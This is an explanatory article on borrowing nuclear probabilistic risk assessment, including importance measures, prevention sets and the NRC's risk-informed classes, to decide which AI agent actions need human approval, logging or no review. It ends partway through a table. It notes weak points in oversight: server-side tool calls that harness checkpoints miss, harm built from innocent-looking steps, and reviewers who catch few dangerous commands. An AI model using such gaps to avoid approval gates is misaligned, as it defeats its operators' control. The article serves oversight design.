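# Using nuclear probabilistic risk assessment to decide which AI agent actions need human approval

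## What agent actions and probabilistic risk assessment are

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for modelling how a complicated system can fail, how likely each kind of failure is and how much harm would follow. It comes mostly from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, uses PRA to help decide which equipment needs the strictest controls and which temporary changes to a plant are safe enough to allow.

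Companies that run AI agents have a similar sorting problem. An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by taking actions through software tools, in repeated steps. It might read a file, query a database and then send an email. Most such actions can do little harm, but a few can do a great deal, so a company has to decide which a person should approve in advance, which to record and which to leave alone. It could decide roughly as nuclear regulators do, by modeling the ways the agent could cause a serious loss, estimating how much each kind of action adds to the risk, and having people review the kinds that add the most.

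### How an agent acts

A language model produces text, so other software has to carry out actions such as deleting a file or issuing a refund. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own".

A shop might use an agent to handle complaints about late parcels. The shop's software sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured request that contains a tool's name and arguments, for example the order lookup tool and an order number. The software runs the lookup and sends the result back to the model, which may then request another tool, perhaps the one for refunds. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the same arrangement for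 the models it hosts. Each tool call is one action, and an action class is a group of similar actions that get the same level of oversight, such as all refunds under £50.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the software around the model, which engineers now call a harness. A harness runs the loop and holds the rules about what the agent may access or change. It usually also caps the number of steps, the cost and the time.

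The harness can intervene between the request for an action and its execution. Programmers do this with hooks, which Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes. A hook is the operator's own code, set to run at a particular point, such as just before or after a tool call. A hook that runs before the call receives the tool's name and arguments and can allow the call, deny it, ask a person, or defer it, which ends the agent's turn so that the call can resume later. When several rules disagree, a single denial blocks the call. A hook can also change the request, for instance by redirecting every file write into a sandbox, a closed-off area where mistakes matter less.

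A tool call's arguments can matter more than the tool's name. A rule for all shell commands applies equally to listing a directory and erasing it. One of Anthropic's examples is a narrower rule that blocks writes to `.env` files, where programmers often keep passwords, but allows other writes.

Tools that run on the model provider's servers are an exception. For Claude, these include web search and one form of code execution. Several such calls can finish before the customer's software receives any response. The customer chooses whether to enable the tool but usually cannot pause a single call, so a checkpoint in the customer's harness may miss some of the agent's actions.

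### Three levels of oversight

An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person allows or refuses it. It is the strictest level of oversight and the only one that lets a person prevent the harm. It also causes the most delay, because the agent is idle while somebody reads the request.

Logging lets the action go ahead at once and keeps a record for later review. Anthropic's hooks can write the record in the background so that the agent does not wait, but a background hook cannot block an action because the agent has already moved on. Logging therefore suits actions whose harm is reversible, such as editing a database with good backups. It does not suit sending confidential files, because a log cannot retrieve a file that went to the wrong address.

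Free running means that the action goes ahead and nobody plans to review it. A harness may record everything anyway (Zhou and colleagues describe logs of every model call, tool call and use of memory), so logging differs from free running in that a person or program goes through the record.

Many systems use conditions to move an action from one level to another. Zhou and colleagues describe escalation triggers, where the agent runs freely until it is about to do something such as handle sensitive data or take an irreversible action, and then pauses for a person to approve it. These triggers are conditional approval gates, and a risk model, if it worked, would supply the condition.

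### How PRA works

The NRC's question-and-answer report on PRA defines risk through three questions: what could go wrong, how probable it is, and how much harm it would do. This definition goes back to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick. Many people instead define risk as probability multiplied by consequence. That makes it easy to compare a plant with a numerical target, but it hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones. A loss of £1,000 every year and a loss of £1 million once in a thousand years both average £1,000 a year, but few companies would guard against them in the same way.

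Analysts first name the harm they want to avoid, which engineers call the top event. For a reactor, this is usually damage to the fuel in the core. Next, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, they list the initiating events (disturbances that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe) and estimate how often each one happens. For each initiating event, they draw an event tree, a diagram of how the plant's safety systems and operators respond, which branches into success or failure at each point. They then estimate the failure probabilities using fault trees, which break the failure of a whole system down, through ANDs and ORs, into the failures of single parts.

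*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) uses a pipe rupture to illustrate an event tree. The small example here uses the same event, with numbers made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

A pipe that carries cooling water breaks, on average, once per thousand reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). An emergency injection system should then push fresh water into the core. It has two pumps, A and B, either of which is enough, and both feed through one shared valve. If injection fails, the operators can still start a backup supply by hand, but they fail to do so in time in one case out of ten. The event tree has three endings: injection works, injection fails but the backup works, or both fail and the core is damaged.

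In the fault tree for the injection system, injection fails if the valve sticks OR if pump A fails AND pump B fails. If the valve has a failure probability of 0.001 and each pump 0.02, both pumps fail together with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and injection fails with probability of about 0.001 + 0.0004 = 0.0014. (This sum double-counts the case where the valve and both pumps all fail, but the error is negligible with numbers this small.) The frequency of core damage from this pipe break is then 0.001 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or about once in seven million reactor-years.

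The cut sets give the same result. A cut set is a set of failures that together are enough to cause the top event. Analysts keep only the minimal cut sets, which would no longer be enough to cause the top event if any one failure were removed.

| Cut set | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks, valve sticks, backup fails | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pipe breaks, pump A fails, pump B fails, backup fails | 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
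| Total | | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

A pump is twenty times as likely to fail as the valve, but the valve accounts for most of the risk because it has no backup. An inspector with time to check only one part should probably check the valve. Engineers have formal measures of importance for making this kind of choice.

Trainees on the PRA course at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, learn to go through a cut set and name the barriers that have to fail before core damage. A short cut set means few barriers. Regulators want several independent barriers so that no single failure leads to core damage, an approach they call defence in depth.

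Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that one pump failure in twenty has a cause that stops both pumps, such as the same maintenance mistake on each. The probability of losing both pumps that way is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, more than double the 0.0004 probability of two independent failures, and the total rises from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the NRC notes that analysts pay particular attention to it. Estimating the operators' one-in-ten failure rate also requires a separate method, human reliability analysis, in which analysts estimate the chance of a mistake from the training, the procedures and the conditions that people would face at the time.

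Analysts add up the frequencies of the cut sets for every initiating event to get the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. The NRC defines core damage as fuel damage bad enough that the radioactive material, if it escaped, could significantly affect public health. A Level 1 PRA stops here. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material gets out of the plant, and Level 3 estimates the resulting illness and economic loss, with more uncertainty at each stage.

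For American boiling-water reactors, the studies that the NRC reviewed estimated CDF at between about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one accident in 250,000 reactor-years at the best plant and one in 12,500 at the worst. Each figure is a mean that averages over the analysts' uncertainty, which can be large. In an NRC example, an analyst is 90% sure that a plant's CDF lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The median is 10⁻⁵, but the high values raise the mean, which regulators use, to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

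Accident rates can also be estimated by counting past accidents, as several researchers did after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Cochran divided 11 events by 14,400 reactor-years of operation worldwide and got about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, ten times the top of the American range. The NRC objects that this treats reactors of every design and decade as identical, when their layouts and sites differ and many have changed since earlier accidents. Pumps and valves are much more alike, so analysts can reasonably pool data on their failures. This is a fair reason to prefer PRA for comparing options at a particular plant, but it does not eliminate the gap between the estimates, and the NRC accepts that a large gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

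### From the Reactor Safety Study to "risk-informed" decisions

Farmer, a British nuclear safety specialist, proposed the general framework in 1967, and the NRC dates the first full-scope use to its own Reactor Safety Study of October 1975. The study had gaps, including only a cursory analysis of the fire at the Browns Ferry plant earlier that year. Regulators at first made little use of the method outside special questions such as tornadoes and aircraft crashes. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, both major investigations recommended using PRA more widely. The NRC settled its general position in a policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995). The NRC wanted more PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, both to drop needlessly strict rules and to justify new ones. During the consultation, one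 commenter worried that the policy leaned toward deregulation and another that it would add a layer of regulation. The Commission answered that it did not intend to replace defence in depth with PRA.

What this means for a decision is clearest in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174 and now in its third revision. It covers the case where a plant's owner wants to change the terms of its licence and offers a risk calculation in support. The NRC expects such a change to meet five principles:

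1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the owner is openly requesting an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and in keeping with the NRC's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors the effects by measuring performance.

Only one of these, the limit on increases, depends directly on a calculated risk figure. The NRC can still refuse a change that raises CDF only slightly if it removes an independent barrier. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" because it considers the calculation alongside engineering judgement and the existing rules. It is still extending the approach, and in June 2026 it issued guidance on risk-informed evaluation of plant changes that applies across reactor technologies (NRC, 2026). The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory have allowed larger increases in risk,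 but it allows only small ones because the estimates are uncertain and new safety issues keep turning up even in a mature industry. A system that closely followed nuclear practice would therefore not exempt an agent's actions from human approval based on a calculated risk figure alone.

### The argument for using PRA on agent actions

The argument depends on all four of these premises: human attention is too scarce to review every action, a few actions carry most of the risk, a risk model can identify those actions well enough, and human review removes much of the risk from the actions a company chooses to review.

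There is fairly strong evidence that human attention is scarce. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers faced dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day and approved 97% of them. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic suspects that many people were approving by reflex, which engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, probably in part because approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply.

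That second study also has the best available figure on concentration. Of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Cursor, which makes another programming tool, reports that only a small share of agent actions need a check by its automated reviewer, since fixed lists of permitted commands and sandboxes already cover many of the others. Both figures are consistent with the premise but don't establish it, because they are shares of actions, not of risk. In Anthropic's study, Claude itself judged each call separately, so the results would not show harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps. The calls date from late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half came from software engineering, where many actions are easy to reverse.

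The concentration of risk is useful only if someone can tell in advance where the risk lies. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can adapt fault trees and event trees to advanced AI, and cites the safety record of industries that use such methods. It also concedes that nobody has a blueprint of an AI model's internal logic, whereas engineers have one for a reactor. The paper is mainly about large-scale harm from AI in general, so applying the method to single tool calls goes a step further. That step may be easier in some respects, because sorting actions requires only a ranking. A risk model that overstates every probability tenfold still ranks the actions correctly, but the ranking may be wrong if the model overstates the danger of refunds tenfold and gets emails right.

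For approval to reduce risk, reviewers also have to stop harmful actions. Suppose the actions that need approval carry 90% of the total risk. If reviewers stop half of the harm from those actions, approval removes 45% of the total risk. In a controlled study by Anthropic, paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, approval would remove about 12% of the total risk, even though the risk model selected the right actions for review.

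## Measures of how much each part contributes to risk

In the pipe-break example, the shared valve accounted for most of the risk although it failed far less often than either pump. This is easy to see with three parts, but a real plant's model can contain several thousand, so analysts rank them by importance measures, which are calculated from the risk model to show how much each part matters. There are several measures because a part can matter in different ways. It may cause much of the current risk, or it may be so reliable that it causes almost none but still be the only thing that prevents an accident.

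### The four common measures

Each measure compares the total risk under different assumptions about one part. Let R be the total risk in the unchanged model, R₀ the risk if the part could never fail, and R₁ the risk if the part has already failed. The risk can be a probability or a frequency, such as core damage frequency (CDF).

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) | (R − R₀) / R | What share of today's risk involves this part failing? |
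| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | R / R₀ | By what factor would risk fall if this part were perfect? |
| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | R₁ / R | By what factor would risk rise if this part had failed? |
| Birnbaum importance | R₁ − R₀ | How much risk depends on whether this part works? |

Strictly, FV is the share of total risk that comes from cut sets containing the part's failure. *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure*, a manual page from the engineering software company PTC, defines it as the probability that at least one of these cut sets occurs, divided by the probability of the top event. The formula in the table gives nearly the same number when failures are rare, because a part that never fails eliminates exactly these cut sets.

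RRW and FV contain the same information, since FV = 1 − 1/RRW. For example, an FV of 0.5 corresponds to an RRW of 2. The two measures always rank parts in the same order, so analysts rarely need both. Birnbaum importance is a difference between two risks, while the other three measures are ratios. Analysts have used measures like these for decades. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), an early report for the NRC, defined some of them to judge how much a reactor's containment and safety functions were worth.

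### Why a single barrier can look trivial or vital

Suppose that the top event occurs if A and B both fail, or if C fails. A fails with probability 0.01, B with probability 0.02 and C with probability 0.0000005, or one in two million. A and B fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. C adds 0.0000005, so the total risk is about 0.0002005.

If C were perfect, the risk would be 0.0002, and if C failed, the accident would be certain. C therefore has an FV of 0.0000005 / 0.0002005, or about 0.0025, and a RAW of 1 / 0.0002005, or about 5,000. If A were perfect, only the risk from C would remain. If A failed, only B would protect that side, and the risk would be about 0.02, 100 times the original total.

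| Part | Failure probability | FV | RRW | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.998 | 401 | 100 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.998 | 401 | 50 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.0000005 | 0.0025 | 1.0025 | 5,000 | 0.9998 |

A's FV is 400 times C's, but C's RAW is 50 times A's. Both measures are correct, because C has no backup and its failure would be a disaster, but it fails so rarely that it contributes only 0.25% of the risk. For a part with a small failure probability p, RAW ≈ 1 + FV/p. C's RAW is huge because its failure probability is far smaller than its FV.

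The right measure depends on the decision. If the owner has money to improve one part, C is a poor choice, because even a perfect C would cut the total risk by only 0.25%. If the owner wants to save money by inspecting one part less often, C is the worst choice. If C's failure probability rose to 0.001, the total risk would rise sixfold, to about 0.0012. Adding 0.001 to A's failure probability would raise the total by only 10%. Blanchard and Youngblood, in *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, describe the usual practice in similar terms: FV is used to find the parts that contribute most now, and RAW to find those that could contribute a lot if their reliability declined.

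B fails twice as often as A, but its RAW is half as large because RAW depends mainly on how reliable the remaining parts are after a failure. Losing A raises the risk more because it leaves the less reliable B to prevent the accident.

The measures also differ in how much they depend on good failure data. If the true failure probability of C were 100 times higher than the estimate, its FV would be 0.2 instead of 0.0025, or a fifth of all the risk. Its RAW would fall only from 5,000 to 4,000, and its Birnbaum importance would not change. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, suggest using this property to save work by starting with rough estimates for everything, calculating Birnbaum importance, and then spending most of the time finding good data for the parts that score highest. In this example, that would mean checking the figure for C first.

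### How the rest of the model changes a part's score

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert body that advises the NRC, examined FV and RAW when the NRC was planning to use them to decide which equipment needed special requirements. Its *Proposed Plans for Developing Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999) gives the example of a plant with one initiating event, which happens once in a hundred years, and one protection system, which fails one time in a hundred. The CDF is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The protection system has an FV of 1, since every accident involves its failure, and a RAW of 100.

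The committee then added more protection systems. With one extra system that also fails one time in a hundred, the CDF drops to 10⁻⁶. The plant now relies much less on the original system, but that system still has an FV of 1 and a RAW of 100, because the extra system divides the top and bottom of each ratio by 100. Its Birnbaum importance, however, falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 per reactor-year.

The ratios can also change when the equipment stays the same. The committee added earthquakes to the plant with one protection system, contributing 10⁻³ per reactor-year to the CDF whether or not the system works. The system's FV fell from 1 to 0.09 and its RAW from 100 to 10. Estimates for earthquakes, fires and similar events are often less rigorous than the rest of a PRA, and analysts may make them deliberately pessimistic. An analyst who exaggerates the danger from earthquakes to be cautious therefore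 understates the importance of the other equipment.

Gaps in the model also distort the measures. In its letter *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that incomplete treatment of fires, human performance and periods when the reactor is shut down would have this effect. A valve that matters only during a fire gets a low score from a model that leaves out fires, however carefully the analyst calculates it.

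Even with a good model, RAW is harder to calculate than it looks. The obvious method is to set one component's failure probability to 1 and leave everything else unchanged. In the two-pump example with common-cause failures, the injection system's failure probability is about 0.0024. If pump A is out for planned maintenance, pump B still fails with probability 0.02, so A's RAW is about 9. But if A has broken down for an unknown reason, the same cause may have stopped B. When one failure in twenty affects both pumps, the probability that B has also failed is almost 0.07, and A's RAW is about 29. The committee questioned whether analysts accounted for such effects when they calculated RAW for hundreds of components.

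### The dispute over fixed cut-offs

Turning scores into categories requires choosing a cut-off, such as an FV above 0.005 or a RAW above 2. The 2000 letter objected that different plants used different cut-offs and that nobody knew how these related to CDF.

Cheok, Parry and Sherry had made a similar point in a 1998 article that the committee quoted. They argued that using one FV cut-off for every plant makes no sense if the aim is to control the absolute change in risk, and they objected to a universal RAW cut-off for the same reason. An item with an FV of 0.005 accounts for 5 × 10⁻⁷ core-damage accidents per reactor-year at a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁴, but only a tenth of that at a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁵. If the item becomes twice as likely to fail, risk rises ten times as much at the first plant as at the second.

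William Vesely, for whom Fussell-Vesely is partly named, responded with "supplemental viewpoints" in the same journal, and Cheok, Parry and Sherry replied in *Response to 'Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures'* (1998). In a separate article that year, Vesely discussed plans by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to choose components for inspection by their FV. He objected that FV did not guarantee that the list would include every important contributor, and that relying on it could lead to unsafe conclusions. Part C illustrates the problem, since its FV of 0.0025 is below the 0.005 cut-off even though its failure alone causes the accident. Vesely's objection is compatible with the one from Cheok, Parry and Sherry. Adjusting the FV cut-off to each plant's CDF would answer theirs but could still leave C off the list.

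Some later work tries to connect the scores to a limit on total risk. In *Deciding with thresholds*, Borgonovo and Cillo (2017) propose a measure that takes account of the acceptable level of risk, which the decision-maker must still set. Analysts can calculate the measure from RAW and RRW without running the model again.

### Importance of groups

The 2000 letter also pointed out that analysts usually calculate importance for one item at a time, while many decisions affect whole groups. Suppose an owner wants to cut maintenance on ten valves, each with an FV of 0.003. Each valve is below the 0.005 cut-off, but together they account for 3% of the risk if they appear in separate cut sets.

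Adding the scores of individual parts doesn't always give the right score for a group. In the A, B and C example, A and B each have an FV of 0.998, which adds up to almost twice the total risk. The correct FV for the pair is still 0.998, because both failures belong to the same cut set. Adding RAW values gives far too low a figure. The separate values are 100 and 50, but if A and B have both failed, the accident is certain and the RAW of the pair is about 5,000. An analyst can get the right answer by recalculating the model with the whole group failed or the whole group perfect, but must repeat this for each group that somebody might want to treat differently.

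Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, introduced the differential importance measure (DIM), which does add up. It is based on small changes. If part i has a Birnbaum importance of Bᵢ and its failure probability rises by a small amount Δpᵢ, the total risk rises by about Bᵢ × Δpᵢ. DIM is the part's share of the total rise when all the probabilities change:

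DIMᵢ = BᵢΔpᵢ / (B₁Δp₁ + B₂Δp₂ + … + BₙΔpₙ)

The differential importance measures (DIMs) of all the parts sum to 1, and a group's DIM is the sum of its members' DIMs. Borgonovo (2007), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, found that analysts can therefore calculate the DIM of any group without running the model again, but cannot estimate a Birnbaum importance for a group.

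The result depends on which small changes the analyst assumes. If every failure probability in the example rises by the same percentage, A and B each have a DIM of about 0.499 and C has about 0.001. If every probability rises by the same absolute amount, say one in a billion, C has 0.97, A has 0.02 and B has 0.01. The disagreement between FV and RAW therefore recurs within DIM, but with DIM the analyst has to state the assumption behind the ranking.

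DIM also leaves out interactions between large changes. With equal absolute changes, A and B together have a DIM of only 0.03, but losing both makes the accident certain. DIM is therefore better suited to assessing slightly looser maintenance across many parts than the loss of several barriers at once.

### Top event prevention analysis

Top event prevention analysis looks for a set of parts that would prevent the top event if they all worked, rather than ranking parts individually. Youngblood (1998), in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*, compared it with importance measures as a way to classify components. Several American plants had adopted it by 2000.

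An analyst begins with the minimal cut sets and chooses a level of prevention. At level 1, a prevention set must include at least one part from every cut set. At level 2, it must include at least two, so that one can fail without causing the accident. The analyst can exclude parts that fail too often to count as protection. Software then finds the smallest sets that meet these requirements.

For A, B and C, the two prevention sets at level 1 are {A, C} and {B, C}. Both include C, whatever its failure probability. Level 2 is impossible because C is alone in its cut set, so there is no second part to choose. The software used in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa, 2024) handles such cases by inserting a placeholder for the missing part. This gives the analyst a list of places where the plant has fewer barriers than the rule requires.

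The other advantage concerns backup equipment. Blanchard and Youngblood describe a compressed-air system with three parallel compressors and a backup nitrogen supply. The usual cut-offs for FV and RAW select the nitrogen supply and the air filters but none of the compressors. Each compressor looks dispensable because there are two others. If the owner neglected all three for that reason, they might all fail. The level 2 prevention sets include the nitrogen supply, the air receivers and at least one compressor.

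Blanchard and Youngblood also compared the two methods on a model of a real type of plant, a pressurized-water reactor. They wanted to know which electrical equipment inside the containment building the owner should qualify, meaning show that it can survive the heat and steam of an accident. Of about fifty groups of components, FV selected 13 and a level 2 prevention set contained 17. RAW was no help because it measures the effect of setting a failure probability to 1, and unqualified equipment already had a failure probability of 1 in the model. They then recalculated the CDF, assuming that all the selected equipment survived and all the rest failed.

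| Equipment that survives | CDF per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| All of it (base case) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 13 groups selected by FV | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 17 groups selected by prevention analysis | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The plant's risk rose to more than seven times the original when groups were selected by FV, but only slightly when they were selected by prevention analysis. The comparison somewhat favours prevention analysis, because it selected four more groups and is designed for this kind of test, where everything outside the chosen set fails. Blanchard and Youngblood acknowledge that a lower FV cut-off might be necessary, but they do not report how well one would have worked. Still, the result is good evidence that neglecting many parts together can be unsafe even when each part has a low score.

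Robert White, an engineer at the Palisades plant in Michigan, made this argument at a meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000) a week before the letter. He said importance measures can identify what is important but have difficulty showing what is unimportant, and so give "half the story". In several applications, his team assumed that everything outside the prevention set had failed, and in most of them the CDF less than doubled. The increase was still too large to meet the NRC's guidance, though White noted the assumption was far more pessimistic than reality.

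George Apostolakis, the committee's vice-chairman, who later helped develop DIM, asked White whether the method threw away PRA's main benefit, which is ranking accidents by probability. White replied that engineers at Palisades had brought the probabilities back in afterwards. They used prevention analysis to choose the significant check valves, then used importance measures to decide how much maintenance each one should get. White also pointed out that a prevention set is more stable than a ranking. If analysts add earthquakes to the model, they may have to add parts to the set, but the existing parts stay in it, whereas every part's FV changes.

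Ignoring probabilities is most attractive where nobody can estimate them. Youngblood and colleagues are adapting prevention analysis to cyberattacks on nuclear plants because they consider estimates of attack likelihood "controversial at best". Even so, they used an importance measure to add parts to the set the method produced. One of their problems had nearly 150,000 cut sets and potentially hundreds of millions of prevention sets, so limited computing power twice forced them to discard the larger candidate sets partway through the calculation.

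### The case for using the measures to screen

Defenders of FV and RAW accept most of these limits but say the measures are meant only for a first sort. At the same meeting, Tom Hook, who managed nuclear safety oversight at the San Onofre plant in California, called them "acceptable as a screening tool" if analysts also did sensitivity analyses, changing the assumptions to see whether the result holds. Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues (2024) develop new measures in *Development of Risk Importance Measures for Dynamic PRA Based on Risk Triplet* but still regard the traditional ones as practical for nuclear regulation.

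Hook's real test was to recalculate the entire model with pessimistic values for everything a proposed change might affect. For a proposal to test certain valves less often at San Onofre, the plant's analysts also calculated what the risk would have been over a year of actual operation with the longer intervals. A calculation like this covers all the valves together, so it can reveal a group effect that the individual scores miss. Hook therefore saw no particular advantage in prevention analysis. However, recalculating does not help with accidents that the model leaves out.

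Rick Grantom of the South Texas Project nuclear plant gave an example of how sensitivity analysis can change a rating. One pump was normally used only for pressure tests after a shutdown, but it had a separate power source, so it could also supply water to the seals of the main coolant pumps in a blackout. It scored medium or low in most of the calculations. When the analysts varied their assumptions, its failure to start scored high in a few cases, so they recommended a high rating to the panel of plant experts that made the final decision.

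Apostolakis was uneasy about how much people relied on this panel. When somebody found a flaw in an analytical tool, the usual response was that "the expert panel will take care of it", which Apostolakis thought removed the incentive to fix the tool. Gary Holahan of the NRC's staff agreed that using imperfect models reduced some of the pressure to improve them, but said that waiting for better ones might take five years.

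In its letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended calculating the effect on CDF directly wherever possible. This is often impossible because nobody has measured how much a stricter purchasing or testing rule changes a component's failure rate. Importance measures are then a reasonable substitute. The committee wanted the panel to understand the limits of whichever method it used and to see the results of sensitivity analyses and alternative methods. A panel that saw only the FV of part C might well remove the strict controls on it, but would probably keep them if it also saw the RAW.

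## How nuclear regulation grades requirements by safety significance

American reactor owners have traditionally classified equipment as either "safety-related" or not. Equipment is safety-related if the plant needs it to cope with design basis events, a fixed list of accidents that designers must assume. It then gets "special treatment", which means requirements for testing, paperwork, purchasing and independent oversight that go beyond normal industrial practice. In November 2004, the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.69, a regulation that lets owners also classify equipment by how much it matters to safety, and relax special treatment for items that matter little. This is probably the closest nuclear model for sorting agent actions, because it changes how much the equipment is checked but not what the equipment does.

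The old "safety-related" label takes little account of probability. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the notice that introduced the rule, points out that the list of accidents leaves out a reactor vessel rupture as too improbable. But the label does not reflect how often the plant needs an item or how many backups that item has. When owners carried out PRAs, they found that some safety-related equipment mattered little and some equipment without the label mattered a lot.

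### The South Texas pilot

The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, was the first to test the idea. In March 1996 its operator asked the NRC for permission to use graded quality assurance, which applies stricter or lighter requirements to an item depending on how much it matters to safety. The NRC agreed in November 1997, and the plant reduced the requirements for many items.

The benefits were disappointing because an item with lighter quality assurance still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, accident conditions and the engineering code for pressure equipment, so a replacement part remained expensive. In July 1999 the operator asked for an exemption from many of these rules, and the NRC granted it in August 2001. The NRC later described its review as a "proof-of-concept". The plant's trouble with graded quality assurance was a main reason the NRC wrote a general rule.

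The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69* reports that a supplier quoted $34,000 for two safety-related flow guides for a valve, while two identical commercial ones cost $842. For a batch of 100 small vent and drain valves, the price fell from $2,400 to $500 each, saving $190,000. By April 2002, South Texas had also saved an estimated $300,000 in labour and $60,000 in parts by doing less preventive maintenance on low-significance items. The NRC treated the plant's savings as an upper bound, because it has three parallel sets of safety equipment, called trains, and therefore more items whose requirements can safely be relaxed.

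These savings explain why owners wanted the change, but they are not evidence that the cheaper parts are as reliable. The exemption was only eight months old in April 2002, too short to measure the failure rates of equipment that seldom has to work.

### The four classes

The 2004 rule keeps the old label and divides each side of it in two. This produces four risk-informed safety classes, or RISC.

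| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-significant** | RISC-1: existing special treatment stays | RISC-2: the owner must check that the item's treatment supports the performance assumed in the rating |
| **Low significance** | RISC-3: much special treatment goes, basic duties stay | RISC-4: the listed requirements go, with no new ones in their place |

RISC-2, the class where the rule adds requirements, covers equipment that the old system overlooked. The owner must now monitor this equipment and report any event that stops it from performing a significant function.

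*Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, in its current eCFR text, defines a safety-significant function as one whose loss could seriously affect defence in depth, safety margin or risk. An item can therefore be safety-significant even if it scores low in the PRA.

For RISC-3 items, the rule lifts:

- the NRC's detailed quality assurance criteria, known as Appendix B;
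- the formal programme for proving that electrical equipment can survive accident conditions;
- set schedules and methods for many tests, inspections and repairs;
- leak tests for certain small valves and pipe openings in the containment building;
- particular tests and engineering methods for showing resistance to earthquakes;
- event reports to the NRC and most of the rule on monitoring maintenance, except the part about the temporary risk that maintenance creates.

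A RISC-3 valve must still be able to perform its safety function in an earthquake or an accident. The owner can choose how to show this, but must have "reasonable confidence" in the result, a lower standard than under special treatment. The owner must also inspect and test the valve periodically, correct faults promptly and, for significant faults, find the cause and prevent a repeat. The rule does not let anyone remove the valve or drop that function.

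The price difference can still be large. At the Surry plant in Virginia, a six-inch gate valve cost $15,000 as a safety-related purchase and $600 as an ordinary one.

### Scoring each item

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, published most of the method in its *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), usually called NEI 00-04. The NRC endorsed the procedure for trial use in 2006, in Regulatory Guide 1.201. Owners may propose another method, but should expect a longer review.

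An owner can choose which systems to rate but must rate the whole of each one, because a component may serve several functions. Engineers list the system's functions and match each component to the functions it supports. If one component is significant, they initially rate its function, and everything else that supports that function, as significant too. The owner can later argue that a particular part, such as a valve locked open, could not stop the function.

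The PRA comes next. An item becomes a candidate for the significant class if it meets any one of these criteria:

- its Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), added up over all its failure modes and common-cause failures, is above 0.005;
- the highest risk achievement worth (RAW) of any of its own failure modes is above 2;
- the highest RAW of any common-cause failure that includes it is above 20.

The third cut-off is higher because a common-cause failure disables at least two trains, which would normally raise the risk more than losing one. Analysts apply the criteria to core damage frequency (CDF) and then to large early release frequency, the expected number per reactor-year of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early.

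NEI took the cut-offs from earlier applications that regulators had accepted, so they are open to the same objections as other fixed cut-offs. Using FV and RAW together still avoids some mistakes. Part C in the earlier example would count as significant because it is far above the RAW cut-off, even though it is below the FV one.

NEI illustrates the arithmetic with a valve, A, that has two similar valves, B and C, alongside it.

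| Failure of valve A | FV | RAW | Common-cause RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 | – |
| Fails to remain closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 | – |
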